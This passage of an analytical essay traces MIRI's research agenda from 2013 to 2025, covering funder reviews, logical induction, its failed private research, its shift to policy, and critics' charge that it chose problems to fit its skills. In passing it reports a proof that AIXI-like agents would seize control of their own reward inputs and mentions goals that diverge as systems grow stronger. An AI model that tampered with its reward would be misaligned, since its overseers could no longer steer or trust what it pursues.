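Soares (2016), in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*, published the predictions he had made before the reviews came in. He had expected mostly lukewarm verdicts, and he was mostly right, but he had given the paper on proof systems only a 10% chance of a good outside verdict, and it got the best one. To its credit, MIRI had also warned beforehand that reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made real progress, unless they had much more time to talk to its researchers. If the warning was correct, nobody could learn much from the review about whether the search was working.

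Open Philanthropy thought it could defend any sum from nothing to $1.5 million a year, and gave $500,000. It was unsure of its own assessment, partly because Christiano, the adviser who had thought about these questions longest, was also the most favourable. It wanted to reward MIRI for raising the alignment problem early and to keep some people with unusual views in the field. It was not confident that MIRI would do better at machine learning, in which only one recent recruit, Jessica Taylor, had much practical experience. It also suspected MIRI's comparative advantage would shrink as its work came closer to the mainstream. So the funder most sceptical of the agenda still thought MIRI might be better placed to pursue it than to do machine learning. These views are consistent because a comparative advantage in some kind of work doesn't make the work valuable.

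### Why Soares still preferred logic

One adviser gave an example of research that seemed more promising. Q-learning, a popular method of learning from rewards, systematically overestimates the value of its options, and researchers had recently corrected this with a variant called double Q-learning. Soares agreed that this was a good place to focus effort, but he expected machine learning researchers to do such work anyway, so MIRI would make less difference there than on problems they were unlikely to take up.

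Soares did not expect advanced AI to be based on logic. MIRI used logic because mathematicians already had good tools for representing claims such as "this program outputs 7". He wrote that MIRI would happily use better tools when they appeared, but "until then, we're forced to use the tools we have on hand." This is close to the drunk's answer in the streetlight story, though Soares was explaining why he chose a simplified model, not where he thought the solution lay.

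Soares agreed with the advisers that people would probably not have a principled understanding of how the first smarter-than-human systems reason, but he thought making such systems safe without that understanding would be much harder than the advisers expected. He also thought basic research could change which kind of AI came first. This belief matters a good deal to the case for the agenda, because if theorists could steer the field towards AI that people understand, it would not matter much that their theories fitted neural networks badly. The field has not changed direction in this way since.

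### Dewey's estimate

In 2017 Dewey, who led Open Philanthropy's work on technical AI safety, gave his own view of highly reliable agent design, MIRI's name for the central part of the agenda. He was not a hostile judge, since MIRI counted his early work among its own few technical publications before 2013. He and others had spent more than a hundred hours trying to write down detailed arguments for the research, but found the results unconvincing and fell back on a simpler one:

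1. Advanced AI will have a huge impact, and at some point people may no longer be able to intervene.
2. Without a satisfying account of how an AI should reason and decide, its designers will make many mistakes.
3. Even small mistakes in the design could be catastrophic.
4. So people should work out such an account before they build the AI.

Dewey agreed that people should be very worried if they have no account of an advanced AI that makes them confident it is safe, but he doubted that this research would supply one. He could not find a case of anyone using a complete set of axioms for reasoning to predict, explain or fix a problem in an AI system, or to design a system that avoided one. Two accomplished machine learning researchers had told him that AIXI, the mathematical model of an ideal agent, inspired their work, but he considered inspiration a much weaker benefit than MIRI hoped for.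 He thought that if the finished theory was going to apply to advanced AI, some early results should already apply to existing AI, especially if the two kinds of AI were similar.

Dewey also gave weight to how few AI researchers supported the work. MIRI's unusual style and its distance from universities could have explained this, and he took that explanation seriously because few professional philosophers had embraced MIRI's decision theory, which he was pretty sure was a significant advance. But his confidence in the decision theory came mainly from a few philosophers who had studied it seriously, and he had no similar endorsement from AI researchers for agent design. AI researchers had also taken up other problems that MIRI had posed, such as how to make an AI accept correction, so they were not simply ignoring MIRI.

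This is a fair argument, but it adds less than it seems to. Dewey relied most on the opinion of Open Philanthropy's own advisers, so he was largely counting the 2016 review again.

Given these doubts, he gave the research about a 20% chance of significantly helping people build aligned AI if it reached maturity and hardly anyone did other kinds of alignment research. He lowered this to about 10% because he expected other research to solve much of the problem. Some of MIRI's staff were much more hopeful, and he thought there was more than a 1% chance that they were closer to the truth than he was, since they were thoughtful and had a good record on the dangers of AI. Even if the research had only a 10% chance of helping, he wanted somebody to do it because few others would, and he thought MIRI was already about the right size for it.

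The other research he had in mind was mainly Christiano's idea of training an AI to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of. Developers have since moved far in this direction by training language models on human writing and then on human judgements of their answers. So Dewey was right about which approach would fit the AI that people went on to build. It is still an open question whether this approach can make an AI safe when the AI is much more capable than the people judging it.

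Soares replied that he didn't expect most flaws to be catastrophic, because many would stop the system from working and others would be obvious in time. He worried more about early decisions that look minor but are very hard to undo. In the 1970s, for example, the designers of the programming language C chose to mark the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing its length, and programmers were still dealing with the resulting security holes decades later.

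Dewey asked which failures the research would prevent. Another reply from MIRI's side listed several, including that a system's goal might match what people want while the system is weak but diverge once it is strong. According to the reply, though, there is usually no simple link between one problem in the agenda and one kind of failure, because MIRI expected better understanding to help with many failures at once. Basic science often helps in this general way, but when the expected benefit is so general, it is hard to say what result would count as a failed search.

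### Logical induction

The best evidence in MIRI's favour was *Logical Induction*, a result that most of the reviewers had not seen, which Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues published in September 2016. It answers a question that ordinary probability theory cannot handle. One of the outside reviewers had given a good example: what is the probability that the 10¹⁰⁰th decimal digit of π is 7? A sensible person who can't calculate the digit will say about one in ten. But the digit follows from the definition of π, so in the standard theory the probability must be 0 or 1. The theory in effect assumes a reasoner who has already worked out every consequence of what they know.

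Garrabrant and his colleagues treated the reasoner as a market:

1. Each mathematical statement is a contract that pays one dollar if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. The price of the contract on a given day is the reasoner's probability for the statement on that day.
2. A slow but reliable program keeps publishing new proofs, which settle some of the contracts.
3. Traders buy and sell at each day's prices. Each trader is a computer program that follows some fixed strategy and runs reasonably fast.
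4. The reasoner counts as a logical inductor if no such trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss.

Suppose the ten contracts for the possible values of some digit cost only 80 cents altogether. Exactly one of them will pay a dollar, so a trader who buys all ten gains 20 cents. If this mispricing continued for digit after digit, the trader's profits would have no limit, so a logical inductor must eventually bring its prices into line with logic. Or suppose the contract for "this digit is 7" keeps costing 30 cents for new digits, although only one digit in ten turns out to be 7. A trader who sells these contracts takes in 30 cents on each and pays out an average of 10, so the prices must also come to reflect the pattern, even before anyone has a proof.

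"Logical Induction" proved that a logical inductor exists by describing an algorithm for one. The algorithm simulates a growing list of traders and sets prices each day so that their combined strategy can make almost no profit. The paper also showed that a single condition on traders' profits implies many of the properties people want from a good reasoner, including some trust in its own future beliefs.

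Two of the papers that the reviewers found unexciting led to this result. According to Soares, one gave a method that respected the logical relations between statements and the other gave a method that learned from patterns, but the simplest versions of the two did not fit together. He agreed that neither paper was very compelling on its own. One adviser had noticed that MIRI was struggling to reconcile the two methods and thought something more interesting might come of the attempt. Someone who judged the programme one paper at a time would have missed most of its value, at least as mathematics.

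The relevance to AI safety is much less clear. The guarantee concerns what happens eventually, so someone who stops the algorithm on a particular day can't tell how good its prices are. The algorithm is also far too slow to use. Reviewers had raised both objections to the earlier paper on logical relations, and Soares had answered that MIRI was looking for an ideal of good reasoning, not a practical method. MIRI also acknowledged in its 2018 update that machine learning researchers did not use logical induction and that it had never meant them to. Soares was excited because a few years earlier nobody could have written down any theory of this kind.

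In October 2017 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years, two and a half times as much per year as before. MIRI's *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* (2017) calls it by far the largest contribution MIRI had received. According to Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* (2017), the main reason was a very positive review of logical induction by one outstanding machine learning researcher interested in safety. Open Philanthropy had not previously found anyone of similar standing who was as enthusiastic. It also worried less that a large grant would look like a strong endorsement, because it had by then made more grants in the field.

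Open Philanthropy's own advisers were still sceptical on balance. One enthusiastic expert is weak evidence that the agenda was the right one, but Open Philanthropy claimed only that there was now a more solid case that the research had a "nontrivial chance" of being extremely valuable. In 2019 it granted MIRI another $2,652,500 over two years and saw the pros and cons much as it had before. In 2016 it had said that it would need a stronger case to keep funding MIRI. By 2019 it had one much-praised theorem as evidence, and MIRI was keeping most of its new work private.

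### The agenda for machine learning

In May 2016 MIRI announced a second agenda, on aligning advanced machine learning systems. Half of its research team (Taylor, Patrick LaVictoire and Andrew Critch) would spend most of their time on it. They asked, for example, how to train a system to avoid large side effects or to recognise when it should ask a person for guidance. MIRI (2016) expected modest progress that year and thought it too early to predict a breakthrough.

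Soares scored MIRI's progress in each area from 1 ("limited") to 5 ("sizable"). MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017) lists these scores next to his predictions. Most of the machine learning work falls in the last two rows.

| Area | 2015 | 2016, predicted | 2016, actual | 2017, predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical uncertainty and related work | 5 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Decision theory | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
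| Trust in successors | 3 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Tolerating errors | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Specifying values | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

MIRI did well by its own standards in areas where it already had experience, but fell short of its predictions in the new areas. It soon gave up most of the new agenda. MIRI's *2017 in review* (2018) says that the problems were highly important but "less obviously tractable" than its other work, and that the researchers on the agenda had moved to other projects.

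This is a mild form of the streetlight effect, since MIRI left problems it considered important for ones where progress was easier. A low q can be a good reason to leave, but a handful of people had searched for only about a year, whereas MIRI had given agent foundations several years. The departures may have caused the decision as much as they resulted from it, because MIRI had few other people with the right experience.

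A better argument for leaving machine learning to others was that others were starting to work on its safety. In 2016 Amodei, Olah and colleagues published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, an agenda that mainstream researchers could easily take up, and funders were beginning to support work of that kind. In *Why I'm donating to MIRI this year*, a donor who had once wanted the field to engage more with mainstream AI research thought that, now that others were doing this, MIRI's abstract work was a better use of new money. This is how comparative advantage should work when people adjust to one another's choices. But MIRI did not give this argument as its reason for cutting back.

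The timing is also odd. In the same 2017 strategy post, MIRI said that its senior staff now expected advanced AI sooner, and that this made it more likely to resemble existing machine learning systems. The obvious response was to do more work on such systems, but MIRI set out to find a replacement for the way people train them.

### New research in private

MIRI described the replacement in November 2018. The ideas came from Benya Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Soares. One aim was to find new foundations for optimisation as an alternative to gradient descent, the repeated small adjustments developers use to train neural networks. MIRI believed that even big improvements in the robustness of existing systems would leave them too opaque to align. The new methods were to be as widely applicable as gradient descent but much easier to understand and align. Researchers would test their intuitions by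 writing software, mostly in the programming language Haskell.

MIRI had changed its methods and hiring a good deal. Previously, it had known how to speed up its research only with an unusual kind of mathematician. Now it wanted strong software engineers, who didn't need a doctorate or machine learning experience. This counts against the idea that MIRI could only do what its mathematicians already knew. But its aim was the same, and Soares told readers who were not excited by logical induction that the new work probably wouldn't excite them either.

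He called the aim "deconfusion", which means becoming able to think about a subject without accidentally talking nonsense. His example was infinity, which confused even the best mathematicians of 1700 but which an educated twenty-year-old can now discuss sensibly. He thought MIRI could do this work partly because its staff shared a taste for foundations, and many had backgrounds in fundamental physics, formal logic or similar subjects.

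MIRI again claimed a comparative advantage in research over outreach. It thought outreach and field-building already took up most of the worldwide effort on AI safety, and that its own time was better spent on "a straight shot at the core research problems". As in 2013, it compared its research with outreach rather than with other kinds of research. It recommended three other technical safety teams, at Berkeley, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but did not say why its comparative advantage lay in alternatives to gradient descent rather than in the problems those teams were studying.

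MIRI also decided to keep most new results private unless it had a specific reason to publish them. Insights about alignment might help people build more powerful AI, and MIRI's researchers said they thought more freely when they did not have to worry about this. MIRI admitted that it would lose scientific feedback, collaborators and donations as a result. It could better afford to lose donations than before, because in 2017 it had raised more than $5.8 million, over two and a half times as much as in 2016. About 42% of the 2017 total was in cryptocurrency.

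*On MIRI's new research directions* (Bensinger, 2018) invited discussion of the update on LessWrong. One reader thought secrecy made sense for a group that wanted only to make research progress, but was a very bad way to build a field. A student planning a dissertation on AI with limited impact was frustrated that he might spend years rediscovering what MIRI already knew. Another reader proposed having separate teams work on different approaches, so that one might notice a fatal flaw that another had missed.

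Donors and other researchers could no longer check MIRI's work and had to take its word for its progress, just after the funder's most careful review had found little progress. For instance, Soares reported that he had come across a solution to the original tiling problem, which MIRI had studied since 2013. He gave no details and said that he was not putting much time into writing papers.

### The failure of 2020

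In 2018 Soares wrote that nobody working on the new research expected it to fail soon. MIRI's *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) announced that progress had fallen short of expectations and that MIRI was scaling the work back. In MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that the project he had been most excited about, the search for foundations that did not depend on gradient descent, had "largely failed". Neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. He was not sure how much of the failure was due to the way they had carried it out.

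This is the best evidence that MIRI could recognise a failed search. After spending nearly four years on a project its leaders had helped to invent, MIRI said publicly that it hadn't worked. But the details stayed private, so other researchers could not learn from the failure. MIRI was also not judging agent foundations itself, which a separate team continued to study.

What the failure implies for the agenda depends on how the work was supposed to help, and people had given several incompatible answers. Rice and Manheim (2022), in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path*, sorted them into four:

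| Argument | What the research has to achieve |
|---|---|
| Incidental utility | Some useful knowledge about AI safety |
| Deconfusion | Clear enough thinking about agents to see what the alignment problem is |
| Precise specification | A theory exact enough for people to build at least one safe advanced AI from the ground up |
| Prediction | A theory exact enough to predict roughly what any advanced AI will do, including one that nobody understands from the inside |

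The precise specification argument requires only that people can satisfactorily understand and predict at least one AI system, while the prediction argument requires that they can do so for every AI system. Rice and Manheim note that incidental utility is the easiest argument to defend, but it gives no reason to prefer this research to any other. The other three arguments each claim that this research is the most important kind and that alignment is impossible without it.

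MIRI's private project came closest to precise specification, since it was looking for a kind of AI that people could understand from the start. Its failure counts against that argument, but not decisively, because it was one attempt by a small group. In its strongest form, an architecture-independent theory would need to offer predictions, and nothing MIRI published comes close to that. A logical inductor is an ideal reasoner, and understanding it perfectly doesn't let anyone predict what a trained network will do next. The advisers' doubts about deep learning in 2016 and Dewey's search for working examples also bear mainly on this argument.

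Logical induction does support deconfusion, at least about probability in mathematics. It is harder to tell whether it made anyone less confused about alignment, because Soares's account of deconfusion provides no outside test. An employee commenting under *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser* (2025) called the agent foundations team "a slam dunk at the time", since many of its ideas had become basic to discussions of agency in AI. The same employee thought the later research push had been the right bet but had produced essentially nothing. Wide use of the team's ideas would be good evidence of incidental utility, but much weaker evidence that alignment was hopeless without the research.

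### From research to policy

MIRI spent 2021 and 2022 looking for a better plan. It kept the agent foundations team at the same size. In *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* (January 2024), its new chief executive, Malo Bourgon, announced that policy and public communication would probably take priority over research. MIRI now wanted governments to agree to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI.

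Bourgon gave two main reasons. The first was that MIRI thought it very unlikely that alignment researchers would succeed in time. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had been more impressive than some of its staff expected, and most of the MIRI researchers who answered a poll in late 2023 predicted human-level general AI in under ten years. The second was that the public and politicians had taken MIRI's warnings much more seriously than it had expected. An article by Yudkowsky in *TIME* had been the magazine's most-read page for a week.

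MIRI had said in 2013 and 2018 that its comparative advantage was in research, not outreach. In 2024 it did not say that this had changed. It had concluded that research was now worth much less than a small chance of stopping the race, and if that was right, it should switch to politics even if it was worse at that than at mathematics. Lisa Thiergart, one of Bourgon's colleagues, disagreed in a footnote. She accepted that MIRI could help with policy in the short term, but thought research was its "greater comparative advantage" after that. She wanted MIRI to hire more people to do experiments, and to support safety standards with its experience in agent foundations.

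A commenter objected to MIRI's pessimism on other grounds, estimating that only about 10 to 20 people had ever tried to develop an original approach to alignment and that many of them shared the same basic assumptions. Physicists had searched for the ether for decades because they all assumed absolute rest, and progress was fast once Einstein dropped that assumption. If MIRI's failures came from assumptions its researchers shared, they were weak evidence about whether other theorists could succeed. This is a fair defence of theory in general, but it also suggests that MIRI should have looked much earlier for people who thought differently.

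At the end of June 2024, the agent foundations team, including Garrabrant, left MIRI to continue as independent researchers (MIRI, 2024). A reader of *MIRI's June 2024 Newsletter* (2024) was surprised, despite understanding why the research no longer fitted an organisation that mostly campaigned for a pause. The reader saw a pause as a way to gain time for solving problems like the ones the team studied, and asked why MIRI would not want to keep supporting the people working on them.

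## 2014 to 2025: the charge that the agenda justified existing skills

By the time the agent foundations team left MIRI, critics had been suggesting for ten years that its agenda justified existing skills. The full charge is that MIRI's leaders chose their problems because they liked and understood a certain kind of mathematics, and worked out afterwards why those problems mattered for safety. Most critics make only part of this charge, and those who studied MIRI most closely endorse the least of it.

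### What the critics said

In 2014 a commenter on LessWrong questioned MIRI's emphasis on mathematical proficiency. The commenter thought MIRI wasn't very interested in people who were good at computer science or AI, and that this "might explain" why it spent so much time on systems like AIXI, which no computer can run. The commenter imagined a company that had cobbled together a dangerous AI asking MIRI for safety features, and MIRI replying that it had nothing compatible with the system "because it's finite". The commenter was only guessing that the skills MIRI favored had influenced its choice of problems, and didn't accuse anyone of inventing reasons for that choice.

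Someone trained in philosophy replied that MIRI used the word "mathematics" broadly, for any precise and concise reasoning, and that its collaborators had varied backgrounds. Another reply pointed out that AIXI had been useful for safety. In 2011 Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau proved that several kinds of AIXI-like agent would seize control of their own inputs instead of doing their task, much as rats in a 1950s experiment kept pressing a lever wired to their brains' reward circuits and stopped eating. This was a real safety result from an uncomputable model, but experiments could teach similar lessons, as one had in 2002 when the circuit turned itself into a radio.

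In May 2015 the organiser of a reading group on Yudkowsky's essays, whom readers called Mark, announced in *Leaving LessWrong for a more rational life* that he was leaving the site. He complained that its members preferred thought experiments to real ones. When people realised that an asteroid might hit the Earth, he wrote, they built telescopes to find the orbits, sent probes to learn what asteroids are made of, and fired projectiles on test ranges to measure the damage. He wanted researchers to approach AI the same way, and thought that the Future of Life Institute, another nonprofit, was doing so and MIRI was not. But he blamed this on philosophy, not mathematics, and praised physicists and engineers for knowing when they have too little information to draw a conclusion.

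A reader commenting on Mark's *Leaving LessWrong for a more rational life* came closer to making the charge. The reader was amazed that MIRI hadn't begun by finding out what AI researchers do, and wrote that it was "almost as if it's intended to be a hobby horse". This is an accusation about motives, but the reader's only evidence was that omission.

John Maxwell, another reader, applied the streetlight charge to the experimenters, warning that people who insist on experiments may study whatever they can test and ignore important questions that are hard to test. For example, nobody can run a controlled trial that compares universes with and without MIRI. He thought AI safety was like cryptography, where theory seemed more likely to be useful, but he was open to specific experiments. He suggested estimating how many of the claims in Bostrom's book on superintelligence could be tested cheaply.

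In another LessWrong discussion, probably from the same year, a critic accused people worried about AI of "rationalizing reasons to not pursue empirical tests", but did not say whether their skills were the reason.

Near the end of 2024, a researcher whom MIRI used to fund made a more informed complaint. The researcher listed among MIRI's faults an echo chamber, too little attention to earlier research, and "looking for nails instead of looking for hammers". The last fault recalls Kaplan's small boy with a hammer, and it is the closest anyone on MIRI's payroll came to saying that the agenda justified existing skills. But the same researcher believed that any serious approach to alignment needs the broad goals of agent foundations. Asked which earlier research MIRI had neglected, the researcher named learning theory, complexity theory and control theory, all of which are mathematical. The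 complaint is that MIRI used too few kinds of mathematics, and even a machine learning engineer who agreed with it would have advised MIRI to hire mathematicians.

About a year later, someone who had worked in and around machine learning since the 1990s compared MIRI with Cyc, a project begun in 1984 to give a computer common sense by writing down facts about the world as logical rules. The commenter thought MIRI's papers of the 2010s had a "Cyc smell", because they seemed to assume that people could make the inner workings of intelligence mostly legible. Researchers who work with sound or images drop this assumption early, because their data are obviously huge arrays of numbers. According to the commenter, anyone who puts a camera and a gripper on a robot vacuum cleaner will drop the assumption within a year.

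The commenter had mostly read the abstracts of MIRI's papers. When another reader pointed out that Yudkowsky had been criticising Cyc for many years, the commenter accepted the correction but still found the papers a bit off. The commenter was criticising MIRI's judgement, not its sincerity, and stressed that some of the smartest scientists who ever lived had made the same mistake, often for a decade or more.

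The most prominent of these criticisms is Clara Collier's *More Was Possible*, published in *Asterisk* magazine in September 2025. It reviews *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares's book on the danger of superintelligent AI. Collier wrote that today's AI is completely different from anything Yudkowsky imagined in 2008, "yet nothing about the core MIRI story has changed". In the book, he and Soares argue that an AI will have strange goals because developers grow neural networks rather than design them. But Yudkowsky had reached the same conclusion in 2006, when he assumed that people would design an AI by hand and argued that its values would shift as it rapidly improved itself.

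Collier was criticising the argument that AI will kill everyone, and she did not discuss why MIRI had chosen agent foundations. Her review therefore supports the charge only by analogy. If MIRI's leaders kept their conclusion about danger when their picture of AI changed, they may have kept their research agenda in the same way. *Contra Collier on IABIED*, a reply to the review, agrees with her that details matter but calls the review disappointing.

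The people who had examined MIRI's research most carefully criticized the work without claiming that MIRI had invented its reasons for doing it. Karnofsky doubted the staff's ability and the relevance of their theory in 2012, and Open Philanthropy's advisers doubted its relevance in 2016. Wei Dai, who had followed the institute for more than fifteen years, offered a simpler explanation in a comment on *What just happened*, a retrospective on AI alignment. He wrote that people in general are really bad at strategy and philosophy, and that MIRI was too. For years it had planned to build a self-improving Friendly AI with a small team that might include only one philosopher. The retrospective's author replied that this plan at least failed gracefully, because MIRI started with theory and did not put a lot of money and computing power into systems it didn't understand.

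### MIRI's bet against deep learning

Around 2021 a critic told MIRI that it had made a large bet against deep learning and lost. A MIRI staff member agreed that it had bet against deep learning, in two ways. First, Yudkowsky had failed to foresee the success of neural networks. He had expected something other than neural networks or traditional symbolic AI to reach milestones such as mastering Go. Second, MIRI had concluded that people could not align deep learning systems, so it had tried to come up with kinds of AI that would be easier to align. It had thought this would probably fail but was worth trying.

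Yudkowsky's forecast was wrong. The attempt to find an alternative is harder to judge, because MIRI expected it to fail. A project with a 5% chance of success can be an excellent use of money, so this one's failure in 2020 is little evidence about whether it was worth trying. But it was the best use of MIRI's time only if the same effort on neural networks would have been less likely to succeed.

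The staff member said MIRI was as pessimistic about neural networks as ever and asked for reasons to think otherwise. The critic suggested developing AIs inside simulated worlds and copying the brain circuits behind human empathy and altruism. The staff member thought this was a project for people with centuries to spare, and that developers might have only months or a few years to prevent a disaster after building a general AI.

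The case for MIRI's choice therefore depends on its belief that neural networks are nearly impossible to align. That belief may be correct, but MIRI had done too little work on machine learning to check it.

In 2025 another MIRI employee answered people who agreed with Collier. The employee said that the choice between symbolic AI and deep learning had never been central to Yudkowsky's argument. The employee granted that some of Yudkowsky's guesses about it had been wrong, but said Yudkowsky had always believed that any sufficiently powerful AI would be very hard to make safe. The employee compared this with playing against Stockfish, a chess program so much stronger than any human that anyone can predict it will win, even though nobody can predict its moves.

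This is a reasonable defence of MIRI's warnings, but not of its research agenda. A player can predict a loss to Stockfish without knowing how the program works, but changing how it plays requires that knowledge. The employee partly conceded this, saying that the architecture might determine whether reliable alignment was possible. The architecture therefore matters a great deal to what people should study, even if it makes little difference to how worried they should be.

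The same discussion also shows the risk of relying on people's memories. A critic claimed that in 2015 or 2016 Yudkowsky still thought symbolic AI was more likely than deep learning to lead to general AI. Someone else cited a 2008 post in which Yudkowsky wrote that traditional symbolic AI would not produce general intelligence even on a computer the size of the moon. In January 2026 the critic looked up the old Facebook exchanges, found that some important details of the recollection were wrong, and told readers to treat it as unreliable.

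### The price of machine learning researchers

Money could also explain why MIRI had so few machine learning researchers. In the discussion from about 2015, one participant suspected that the researchers who could help most were worth too much to industry for a nonprofit like MIRI to afford them.

If so, MIRI was following its comparative advantage, because the salary a company will pay a researcher roughly measures the value of the other work they give up. If a machine learning researcher costs $300,000 a year and a mathematician costs $100,000 (invented figures), a charity with $1.2 million can hire four machine learning researchers or twelve mathematicians for a year. It should hire the machine learning researchers only if each would do more than three times as much for safety as a mathematician.

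Cost probably explains part of the choice, since MIRI was small in 2013 and its workshops for mathematicians were cheap. But MIRI didn't mention salaries when it explained its strategy that year. In 2018, when it had more money, it recruited software engineers, whom industry also pays well, and didn't ask for machine learning experience.

MIRI could also have taught its own researchers machine learning. In *I'm Buck Shlegeris, I do research and outreach at MIRI, AMA*, Shlegeris describes a retraining programme he managed, in which MIRI gave people grants to study machine learning for three months. Nobody becomes a leading researcher that quickly, but Soares had moved from software engineering to MIRI's kind of mathematics in about a year, and a mathematician could presumably have made a similar move to machine learning. The cost of experts may explain why MIRI didn't hire them, but not why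 it didn't do more to learn the subject itself.

### Checking the charge against the dates

If MIRI had chosen its agenda to suit its skills and justified it later, four things should appear in the record:

| What the charge predicts | What the record supports |
|---|---|
| The reasons appeared after the choice | Undecided |
| The staff's skills determined the problems | Against in 2013, for by 2017 |
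| Nobody retrained | Against |
| New reasons replaced failed ones | Undecided |

A correct prediction supports the charge only to the extent that the predicted result would be surprising if MIRI's leaders had meant what they said. Suppose 90% of rationalising groups hire mostly people with skills like their own, and 80% of honest groups do too. Someone who learns that a group hires this way should raise their estimate that it is rationalising from 50% to only about 53%.

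MIRI's main safety argument is older than its 2013 strategy. In 2006 Yudkowsky was already calling neural networks too opaque for a Friendly AI, but he had been working on the theory of ideal agents since about 2003. So the argument came before the institute's choice, but it's impossible to tell whether it came before Yudkowsky's own choice. The claim that the theory would help whatever AI people built came later, in 2014 and 2015, so it probably had little to do with the original choice.

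MIRI's later accounts of itself are not much help in establishing the order of events. *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser* describes technical research as MIRI's main focus from 2000 to about 2022, but MIRI had put most of its effort into outreach for years before 2013. This is probably a simplification for donors, but it makes MIRI look as if it had always been a research institute.

MIRI chose mathematics before it hired mathematicians, so the skills of a mathematical staff can't explain the choice. Those skills explain more of what happened later, such as Soares's tractability filter in 2015 and MIRI's retreat from machine learning by early 2018.

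A participant in the discussion from about 2015 gave a kinder account of how MIRI picked its problems, while warning that it was partly hearsay. By this account, several problems seemed about equally important, and MIRI chose the ones that outsiders could best help with. The account fits Yudkowsky's 2013 remark that the Löbian obstacle was "crisp and mathy", and the rule is a sensible way to break a tie. But the people MIRI recruited with mathematical problems then helped judge which problems were important, so after a few years this tie-breaking rule could have had a large effect on the whole agenda.

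Several people at MIRI learned new skills, which is evidence against the charge that the agenda justified the ones they already had. Soares learned logic in order to join, half the research team took up machine learning in 2016, and MIRI turned to writing software in 2018. Throughout, its leaders still wanted a principled theory that would let them understand an AI from the start. The charge is therefore more plausible as a claim that the agenda suited what MIRI's leaders found satisfying, rather than what they were trained to do.

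MIRI first presented its theory as the basis for a Friendly AI, then as useful for almost any design, and by 2018 as a way to become less confused. A critic can fairly say that the reasons changed while MIRI kept studying much the same questions. But the reasons don't contradict one another, and AI was also changing quickly.

MIRI also scaled back its newer research in 2020 and put policy first in 2024, which is hard to explain if it was only protecting the work it preferred. *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* says MIRI abandoned its plan to build a Friendly AI itself mainly because of new evidence about how hard alignment is. It also argues that MIRI had good enough reasons to reject the plan without this evidence. For example, the project would have had to rely on its own theory of what morality is, and its key members would almost certainly have ended up with the power to alter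 the world. On this account, MIRI did respond to evidence but should have seen the problems much earlier.

### Selection

MIRI's agenda could have come to match its researchers' tastes because of who joined, without anyone rationalising. Suppose 1,000 people read MIRI's case for agent foundations, and 100 of them love formal puzzles. Half of the puzzle lovers and 5% of the others find the case convincing, so 50 puzzle lovers and 45 others apply to a workshop. The workshop selects for mathematical ability, so it accepts 80% of the puzzle lovers who applied and 20% of the other applicants. All 49 people who get in sincerely believe in the agenda, and 40 of them love puzzles, compared with one in ten of the original readers.

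There is some direct evidence of this. An early research associate, commenting on *What just happened*, recalled joining the institute "in the hope of doing decision theory math", finding less of the mathematics they liked than they had hoped, and leaving the same year. This was before MIRI turned to mathematics, so the institute was attracting people with this taste even when it had little such work to offer them. By 2018 Soares was describing a shared taste for foundations as one of the staff's strengths. When MIRI turned to policy, a supporter commenting on *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* wondered whether its staff could make the change, since MIRI might have recruited them largely for technical knowledge and "optimism about solving alignment".

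Sceptics leaving a group can have the same effect. When Mark announced that he was leaving LessWrong, a reader asked whether he knew about the "evaporative cooling" of group beliefs. When a liquid evaporates, the fastest molecules escape and the rest is cooler. Similarly, when a group's sceptics leave, the remaining members are more convinced on average, even if nobody has changed their mind. Mark was a critic who had cared enough to run one of LessWrong's reading groups, and he left because he no longer thought he could reform the community from the inside.

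People who stayed may also have had reasons to keep quiet. The researcher who complained about hammers and nails had mostly not felt comfortable saying such things while MIRI was paying them, but added that MIRI had never pressured them and was in no way at fault. But if others MIRI paid felt the same, the published opinions of people close to MIRI were more favourable than their private ones.

Selection explains the later record better than rationalisation does. It accounts for why MIRI's researchers could change their methods but not their taste for foundations, and why they seemed sincere to almost everyone who met them. It doesn't explain the original choice, which Yudkowsky and a few others made before there was much of a group to select. Selection also applies to MIRI's critics, since people who enjoy building working systems are more likely to go into machine learning and to think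 safety research should involve experiments.

Rationalisation and selection call for different remedies. People who are rationalising need to be more honest with themselves about why they hold their beliefs. Honesty won't help much if the problem is selection, because each person's reasons are already sincere. The group instead needs people with other tastes, and has to give them enough influence to change what it works on. Karnofsky made a similar point in 2012 when he complained about MIRI's hiring.

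### What the charge would show about the agenda

If the charge were entirely true, an outsider would have to ignore MIRI's assurance that its problems were relevant. Suppose the outsider would give a mathematical problem picked for fun a 10% chance of mattering for AI safety. If MIRI always vouches for relevant problems but also vouches for half of the irrelevant ones, its endorsement raises the chance to about 18%. If it vouches for every problem it enjoys, the chance stays at 10%. It doesn't fall lower, because a biased endorsement isn't evidence that the problem is irrelevant.

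The charge is at most a reason to disregard MIRI's own testimony about the agenda. It doesn't discredit the opinions of people who had no stake in the agenda, such as the outside academics who reviewed MIRI's papers in 2016, and it has no bearing on whether a theory of ideal agents applies to neural networks. Selection would weaken MIRI's testimony in a similar way, since 40 people who came to MIRI because they shared a taste in research don't provide 40 independent opinions.

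People who know the work well can have very different opinions of its motives and merit. The early research associate contributed a main result to an agent foundations paper and still loves the subject, but doubts that it has much connection to the AI systems people are building now, and calls it "only" an extremely fun field of mathematics and philosophy. The researcher who accused MIRI of looking for nails is still working on a mathematical theory of agents and thinks alignment requires one.

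## What studies of scientists show about changing fields and searching where data exist

MIRI's defenders assume that people do worse work outside their speciality, while its critics assume that people miss better answers by searching where it is easy. Economists and other researchers have measured both effects in other sciences, but not in AI alignment.

### The pivot penalty

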